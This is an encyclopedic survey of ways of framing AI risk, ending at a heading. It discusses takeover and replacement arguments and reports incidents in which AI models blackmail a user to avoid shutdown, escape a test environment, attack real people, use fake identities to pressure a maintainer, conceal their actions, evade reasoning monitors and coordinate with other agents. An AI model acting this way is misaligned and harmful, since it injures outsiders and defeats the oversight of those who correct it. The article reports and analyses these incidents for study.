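# Alternatives to the "humans versus machines" framing of AI risk

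## What a framing of AI risk is

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI), or the way people build and use it, will do serious harm. A framing of AI risk is an account of who or what causes the harm, what people stand to lose, and where one would intervene. The best-known framing is a contest between humans and machines, in which AI systems escape human control and then defeat or replace humanity. Many critics of this framing also think AI is dangerous, but they see the danger in competition between firms and states, in institutions that stop needing people, in dependence on automated systems, or in control of the most capable AI by a small group.

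The idea of framing comes from the study of news. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent to promote a view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes this definition. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American foreign reporting, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

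In writing about AI, too, the proposed remedy can follow closely from what the writers take the threat to be. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts that show this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI smarter than humans could wipe humanity out, wants governments to jointly halt or strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation and overregulation as the enemy and wants technology to develop freely. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm to marginalised communities, wants those communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison uses only one text per camp, which is thin evidence of what a whole camp believes.

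### Framings, forecasts and threat models

A framing does not include an estimate of how likely the harm is, so people who frame a danger in the same way can forecast it very differently. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where opposing arguments diverge. One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is effectively impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and both are arguing about whether humans can keep advanced AI under control. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether society could recover from a failure.

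Across all the opposing pairs on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues traced 40.1% of the root disagreements to beliefs about what causes what, 25.7% to forecasts and only 11.1% to values. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the speakers settled the others. The low share for values is some reason to think that three questions are enough, without Entman's moral one. Framings also seem to matter, since so many of the disagreements were about causes, but the study compared optimists with pessimists, so it did not measure how much people with different framings disagree.

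A threat model is narrower than a framing because it describes the steps that would lead to one particular outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a general pattern for the worst cases: a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, since evidence for one does not establish the others. Many threat models can share a framing. A single AI system seizing power and a thousand systems doing so together are different threat models, but AI is the adversary in both.

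### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden contrasted agents with earlier generative systems, which produced text or images on request.

An AI system is aligned when it does what its developer or operator wants, and misaligned when it pursues something else. This definition is deliberately narrow, so a perfectly aligned system in the hands of a criminal will help the criminal. Misalignment doesn't require malice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more resources, or continued operation, may help a system complete a task even if it is neither conscious nor hostile, although whether it seeks them depends on the system and the limits around it.

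In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain decisive power over the world against the will of humans. This is one kind of existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds of existential catastrophe: every human dies; civilisation collapses and can never recover, though some people survive; or humanity permanently loses any real influence over where civilisation goes, perhaps while remaining alive and well off. A takeover could cause any of the three, but humanity could also lose its influence permanently without one, if people handed over decisions bit by bit until they had no realistic way of taking them back.

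### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, most policy discussion divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as fraud with a faked voice recording. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these two categories cover only the most immediate causes of harm. They added a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and relations among actors that can produce harm even when no one misuses AI and every system works as intended.

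Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railways in 1914. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it let one state track another's missile submarines, fear of losing them could push the second state to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting.

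Structure, in turn, shapes how people build AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off for reasons that a better vision system would not have addressed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

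The source of a harm affects where to intervene. Preventing misuse means working on a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while preventing accidents means working on engineers' skill and caution. When the cause is structural, changing one person's behaviour may leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

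The boundaries between accident, misuse and structural risk are unclear, especially for negligence. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a separate class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It is safer to treat the three as sources of harm that can combine in one event, as they did in the Uber crash.

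### Five framings

In the rivalry framing, AI systems are competitors that could defeat or replace humans. The fear is that misaligned systems more capable than the people trying to control them will take over.

A second group of writers sees AI as a technology under human direction. People design the systems, decide where to use them and profit from them, so any harm leads back to their decisions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises the work of Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who count the human actors as part of an AI system and warn that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the human autonomy behind the harm.

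Others attribute the danger to competition between institutions. Firms and states hand more to AI, with fewer checks, than they would without rivals, because any that hold back fall behind. The long-run worry is gradual disempowerment, in which institutions that no longer need people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers have less and less reason to serve them.

Dependence is a less obvious danger. People and organisations come to rely on an automated system so heavily that they cannot do without it, or can do so only with great difficulty. Then the system fails, someone changes it, or they find that they cannot go back to working without it.

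The last framing concerns who holds powerful AI. A few people, firms or states could use it to gain control that others cannot check. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI to do work that once would have required many people's cooperation.

| Framing | Who or what causes the harm | What people lose | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a rival | Misaligned AI systems | Control of the future, perhaps their lives | The systems: alignment, containment, limits on development |
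| AI under human direction | The people who build and use AI | Safety, rights, fair treatment | Those people: law, liability, professional duty |
| Competition between institutions | Pressure to keep up with rivals | Safety margins, later their influence over institutions | The terms of competition: common rules, treaties |
| Dependence | Reliance that has become too costly to undo | Skills, and the ability to go back | The user's side: fallbacks, training, resilience |
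| Distribution of capability | Whoever holds the most capable AI | Checks on power | Ownership, access and oversight |

Real cases fit more than one row. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) classes AI models' tendency to flatter users as a technological problem, and the fair sharing of AI's energy costs as a problem of incentives. It also blames the flattery on developers who choose to train models that please. Considered alone, that choice makes flattery a problem of human direction. But competition for users seems to be part of the reason so many developers make it, which would make flattery a problem of incentives too.

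### One bank, five dangers

Suppose a bank hands its lending decisions to an AI agent. The agent reads each application, sets the terms and approves or refuses the loan, and no loan officer sees the file.

Few banks have gone this far. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, but a model that scores borrowers has less autonomy than an agent that makes decisions. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, published their own survey in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to make high-impact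 decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe only those firms.

One way to describe the case starts with the agent. On this account, the bank trained it to keep recorded losses low, and it learned that rolling a failing loan into a new one postpones the loss. It is now pursuing something its owners never wanted, and an auditor who noticed would be an obstacle to it. Breeden warned of agents in financial markets whose objectives drift in this way. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of "principal-agent misalignment" and stressed that people have always had to worry about delegates with aims of their own. Getting from a bad loan book to an AI takeover would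 require further steps, above all agents in many institutions that are able to resist correction, and the bank's case includes none of these steps.

Someone who sees AI as a technology under human direction would look at the same loans and ask who set the target. Managers chose to reward low recorded losses and to remove the loan officers. British regulators took this view in an October 2026 statement on personal AI agents. According to Legal 500, they said an agent's autonomy does not lessen the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

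In another version of the example, the agent works exactly as intended, and careful managers want a human to check every refusal. But a rival bank answers applicants in a minute, so customers leave and the managers drop the check. Human review already shows signs of being hard to sustain. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms said agents challenge the idea of a "human in the loop", and Breeden called reliance on a human for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic". Neither the firms nor Breeden attributed this to competition, however, and the speed and complexity of the systems might be enough to explain it. If all banks drop the check, they will eventually not need loan officers, and those employees will lose whatever influence they had over who gets credit.

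Ten years on, the people who knew how to judge a borrower have retired, so if the agent fails, the bank can't lend. The evidence on this loss of expertise is mostly about how worried people are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that firms, especially traditional institutions, were more concerned than regulators about lost human oversight and "collective forgetting", by 60% to 42%. The British survey comes closer to measuring the loss itself. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they had bought.

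The bank and its rivals probably bought their agents, or at least the models inside them. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, for purposes of every kind. In Britain, the three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54% of the provider relationships that firms reported. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists the vulnerabilities that come from relying on a few suppliers: how critical the service is, how concentrated its supply is, and how hard it would be to replace.

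Two dangers follow from this, and writers on finance mostly discuss the first, which is that banks with similar models may make the same mistakes at the same time without anyone intending it. The Global Treasurer's *AI Has Rendered Diversification Strategies Less Effective* (2024) describes a company that borrows from several banks for safety, then finds that they all tighten their terms at once. A workshop report from the Canadian regulator OSFI warns of correlated failures where suppliers train their models on similar data. The second danger is that a supplier, or a government with power over it, could deliberately decide who gets credit at every bank at once. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum that the Bank of England co-chairs, record concern that vendors change their models at short notice and that client firms have little control over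 the changes. That would give a supplier the means to steer credit, though none of these sources reports a supplier doing so.

All of this could happen at one bank. The managers drop human review to keep up with rivals, so at first nobody notices that the agent is rolling over bad loans. By the time someone does, the staff who could have taken over are gone, and only the supplier can repair the model. The five framings can all be true at once, and few people who favour one deny the others outright. They disagree about which danger is largest and what to do first. The order matters because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Requiring every bank to use the single best-tested lending model might well make a misaligned agent less likely, but it would also give one supplier control over lending across the whole country.

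## The case that AI could defeat or replace humanity

People who see AI as a rival fear two different things. One is defeat, or AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power and the humans who object cannot stop them. The other is replacement, in which AI systems become so much better than people at working and making decisions that people stop mattering. Replacement requires no hostile act, and people might agree to every step.

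### From Samuel Butler to the gorilla problem

The fear that machines will replace humanity is older than the fear that they will defeat it. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines, with humans doing the selecting, were improving much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that humans were therefore creating their own successors. He expected the machines to treat people rather well, as people treat horses and dogs, but ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

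The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that machines would soon outstrip humans once they could think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, citing Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

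The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known modern form in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors that lived several million years ago. Gorillas now survive only as far as humans let them, although few people wish them harm. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison fits both the fear of defeat and the fear of replacement, because humans have killed gorillas and have also displaced them by clearing forests.

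### The argument for defeat

Two books argue at length that AI could defeat humanity: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain of the outcome than Bostrom. Both books' arguments depend on the premises that AI systems will become more capable than humans, that their goals will differ from ours, that power is useful for almost any goal, and that people will have too little chance to correct a failure.

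Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. An AI system might win a conflict with less ability than that, as long as it was good enough at research, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer chips switch far faster than neurons, and that a trained system can run as thousands of copies, while a human expert takes decades to train.

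OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly argues in *An Alien Mind* that AI becomes very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it never matches all of them. Pachocki also has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. If that is right, nobody can count on a clever enough machine to work out what is good and then do it. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strange goals are also likely because of how developers train AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until it scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different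 goals could produce the same scores. In their analogy, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugary food supplied energy, but humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy.

Pachocki, too, describes AI as "grown more than designed". He separates goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to achieve the goal it has been set, from the much wider value alignment, which is whether it holds to principles such as honesty in unfamiliar situations. He finds a weakness in each of the two main ways developers train for alignment. Rewarding good behaviour works on average but depends on which situations the training covered. Building on the good conduct a model has learned from human writing can fail when later training pushes the model towards very hard objectives, because it may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to fit the goal.

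The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because evolution has no foresight, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Much therefore depends on whether they would find the problem in time.

The claim that AI would seek power rests on the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. People might die because a superintelligence had other uses for the land and energy they need, or because they could build a competitor. The claim is most convincing for open-ended goals, since a system whose only goal is to finish a small task by Friday, within set limits, gains little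 from controlling the world.

Without the premise about correction, the argument would describe an engineering problem that people could solve by trial and error. Bostrom doubts that trial and error would work, because a weak system with bad goals does best by behaving well until it is strong enough to win. He calls this the "treacherous turn", and it makes good behaviour in testing poor evidence of good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any method of control has to work the first time it is used on a system capable of killing everyone, even though engineers can only have tried it on weaker ones. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

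In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to put numbers on a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided it into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held:

- 65% that people could build sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI by 2070
- 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so
- 40% that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive
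- 65% that some misaligned systems would seek power in ways that did enormous damage
- 40% that this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power
- 95% that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Replacing both 40% figures with 80% would raise the product to about 20%, so much of the disagreement between moderate and severe pessimists could come from just two questions: how hard alignment is, and whether people could contain a failure.

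### The argument for replacement

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave Butler's idea a modern form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits help individuals leave more successors. None of these conditions requires genes or even living things. AI systems already differ from one another, and developers reuse the designs and data of successful models in new ones. The models that firms and customers prefer spread, while others disappear.

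Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. Usefulness would, but so would any other trait that helps a system stay in use, such as deceiving its evaluators, gathering resources or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls these traits selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they promote their own spread, whatever the system feels or intends. Humans also evolved under selection and still cooperate, partly because they help relatives and return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI, because AI systems would have more in common with each other than with humans, and humans would have less and less to offer in return.

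Unlike the case for defeat, this argument does not depend on a superintelligence with a decisive lead or a single day on which control fails, and the first systems to spread could be perfectly obedient. Developers would also have many chances to correct course. Hendrycks himself suggests designing the motives of AI agents carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

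The obvious objection is that people do the selecting, as breeders did when they turned wolves into tamer dogs. The more freely developers and customers can reject a system that performs well but has a worrying character, the more AI development resembles breeding rather than evolution in the wild. Hendrycks thinks competition leaves them little freedom to do this, and his case for replacement depends on that claim.

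### Who holds the view in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and warned that most people could die. That November, Forbes Australia reported, he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason was that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring.

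Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. His wording can sound more like replacement. Goldberg (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, quotes his fear of AI "taking over because it's a better form of intelligence". That June, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, Hinton said the new beings would soon be much smarter than humans.

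Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of catastrophe at over 10 percent. His estimate is hard to compare with Christiano's "high risk", which has a date but no probability.

In his essay of September 2026, Pachocki gives no probability, but he expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people's help by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants binding safety standards and international coordination, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he also wants powerful aligned AI for defence against other AI, and considers that need the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Apart from conflict with AI, he wants to prevent extreme concentration of power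 in a world where a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts.

These statements are judgments, not measurements, and experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI before. Christiano's deserves some extra weight because he had argued for the more hopeful view for years. Pachocki works for a company that benefits when people believe its models are powerful, but advertising is an unlikely motive for asking governments to slow the industry down.

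### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The first incident to become widely known as "rogue AI" was a test set in a fictional office. In May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to an invented user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off milder options until the model chose it. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a deliberate demonstration of what the risks look like. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, complained that many studies of this kind relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The test shows that a model can resort to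 blackmail under pressure, but provides almost no evidence of how often it would.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had got out of an isolated test environment that month and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to OpenAI, an internal research model about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, stresses that no human directed the intrusion and that the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

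A week later AISI found something similar in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as it usually did at the time. In 10 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

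AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic has examined four further incidents, all in security exercises from one outside supplier. According to the prompts, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. It may have stopped only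 by chance, because it continued in most reruns.

### Did the models know?

Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation. If it sincerely believed this, the incidents would have resulted more from misperceiving its situation than from having bad goals. AISI and Anthropic both reran the incidents to find out whether it did believe this.

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attack did not fall. Järviniemi and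 colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its reasons for thinking the targets were simulated did not hold up. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Anthropic reached much the same view of the software package incident. The company first reported that Claude attacked because it thought it was in a simulation, but later decided that it had trusted the model's own account too much. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence without the task history. However, the model did stop when researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet.

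The rates vary widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the original figure for Mythos 5, and Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the company's replay.

| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Original AISI runs with any unsanctioned action (AISI, Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35; five other models: 0 of 44 |
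| Replay of the attack on the open-source project, from a chosen point (Kumari) | 83% | 0–13% across three models |
| Simulated exercise with no solution inside the rules, severely harmful action (Anthropic) | about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

The replay figure is much higher than the original one at least partly because the replay started in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so the figure measures how readily a model continues such a run rather than how often it starts one.

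Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than Mythos 5, so their lower rates look like progress. Anthropic credits changes in training and has some evidence for this, but it warns that both models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed the test. Not every new model has improved. Pachocki called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but three weeks later AISI reported that Astra carried out this type of attack in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both claims could be true if Astra behaves better on average but worse in this kind of exercise.

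### How far the incidents support the premises

The incidents best support the premise about goals, though in a weaker form than Yudkowsky and Soares give it. Anthropic did not want Mythos 5 to attack strangers, and training had failed to prevent it. But Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, and AISI also concluded that its agents were trying to finish the exercise. The models were too single-minded about a goal that people had given them, which is different from wanting something alien. Whether this counts as "rogue AI" is disputed.

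The evidence for the premise about power is real but small in scale. Agents acquired accounts, passwords and internet access because these were useful for the task, as Bostrom's argument predicts. But the agents in AISI's exercise never tried to break out of their test environment, and the only clear case of self-preservation is the blackmail that researchers had engineered. The exercise also produced some evidence on whether AI systems would act together. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

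The record on correction is mixed. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic did not find a January 2026 incident until August. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the software package attack because that reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal. Pachocki expects such monitoring to become less reliable as models get better at controlling their reasoning and need to write less of it down. Even so, people noticed these failures, published them and changed how they train models. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that recovering from small failures is little evidence about the first one that is too large to survive. They may be right, but that also means no run of successful recoveries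 could be strong evidence against their view.

This evidence does little to support the premise about superhuman capability. An agent that cannot persuade one volunteer to accept its code is far from being able to defeat a government. Forecasts of much stronger systems have to be based on the general pace of AI progress.

The incidents also do not show which systems spread, so they do not test whether AI could replace humanity, but the dispute over the newer Claude models is relevant to that question. If better training made the models safer, developers are breeding out a dangerous trait, as dog breeders did. If the models have only become better at recognising tests, developers are favouring systems that look safe to evaluators, and looking safe is one of the traits Hendrycks expected selection to spread.

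## The case that AI is a technology under human direction

If people never give a dangerous AI system the means to do much harm, it matters less whether developers can remove dangerous traits from AI. People decide which tasks a system gets, which accounts and machines it can reach, and who is liable when it fails. Writers who stress these decisions see AI as a technology under human direction, and they expect the serious harm to come from the people and organisations that use it.

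The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They criticize both hopeful and fearful forecasts for treating AI like "a separate species" that is highly autonomous and may become superintelligent. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

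*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes present AI, predicts its foreseeable future and prescribes how to treat it. The prediction covers only what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and it extends only to a world with much more advanced AI than today's. They decline to guess what comes after that, which they compare to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The prescription is partly meant to make the prediction come true. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they accept that human choices could still lead to radically different futures, such as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI agents become better than people at almost every task within about two years.

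### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people group together as "AI progress". Methods are the underlying techniques, such as large language models. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption is when people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Each has its own speed, and a breakthrough in methods does not automatically speed up the other two. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits adoption into an early phase and a later phase of adaptation, and lists what slows each stage.

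| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Systems can do a task but not reliably | Trials with working professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time; safety concerns | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

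The gap between methods and applications is widest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as was safe. Benchmarks can hide the gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but, as Narayanan remarks, answering bar exam questions is not a lawyer's daily work.

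Electricity is the main historical example of adoption. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors were common but had barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reports in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025) that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Narayanan adds that nobody seems to have found a particular task at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests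 that a job may be more than a set of tasks, in which case automating the tasks would not eliminate the job.

The three speeds matter for safety because, on this view, AI does harm when people deploy it, and many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Companies, professions, courts or governments can intervene at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry much less than Christiano or Pachocki about how fast the methods improve.

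### Intelligence and power

The argument that AI will defeat humanity holds that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power and that people will then lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Those who predict defeat expect such efforts to fail, so they worry about the goals a powerful system would have.

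Power here means the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that this makes the claim true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human who uses it. In chess, human partners have contributed nothing to the best computers' play since about 2013, though the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human with a computer would beat the best computer alone.

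Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the chess example and consider it unusual because fast calculation matters so much in chess. They predicted that few real-world tasks would turn out like chess. In particular, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction is now in some doubt. According to oliviahelens, writing in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median forecaster from the general public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected the models to match the best humans by mid-2027. That would still be consistent with the prediction, but a clear lead for AI would contradict it.

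The evidence on persuasion is less direct. oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. However, people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction was about people acting against their own interests.

AI has already overtaken people at tasks other than chess. oliviahelens puts the accuracy of protein structure prediction at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold and about 90% with it. In mathematics, an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and other systems have found new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years. Neither task depends on quick moves as chess does, so speed seems to be a poor guide to where people will keep up.

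### Control without alignment

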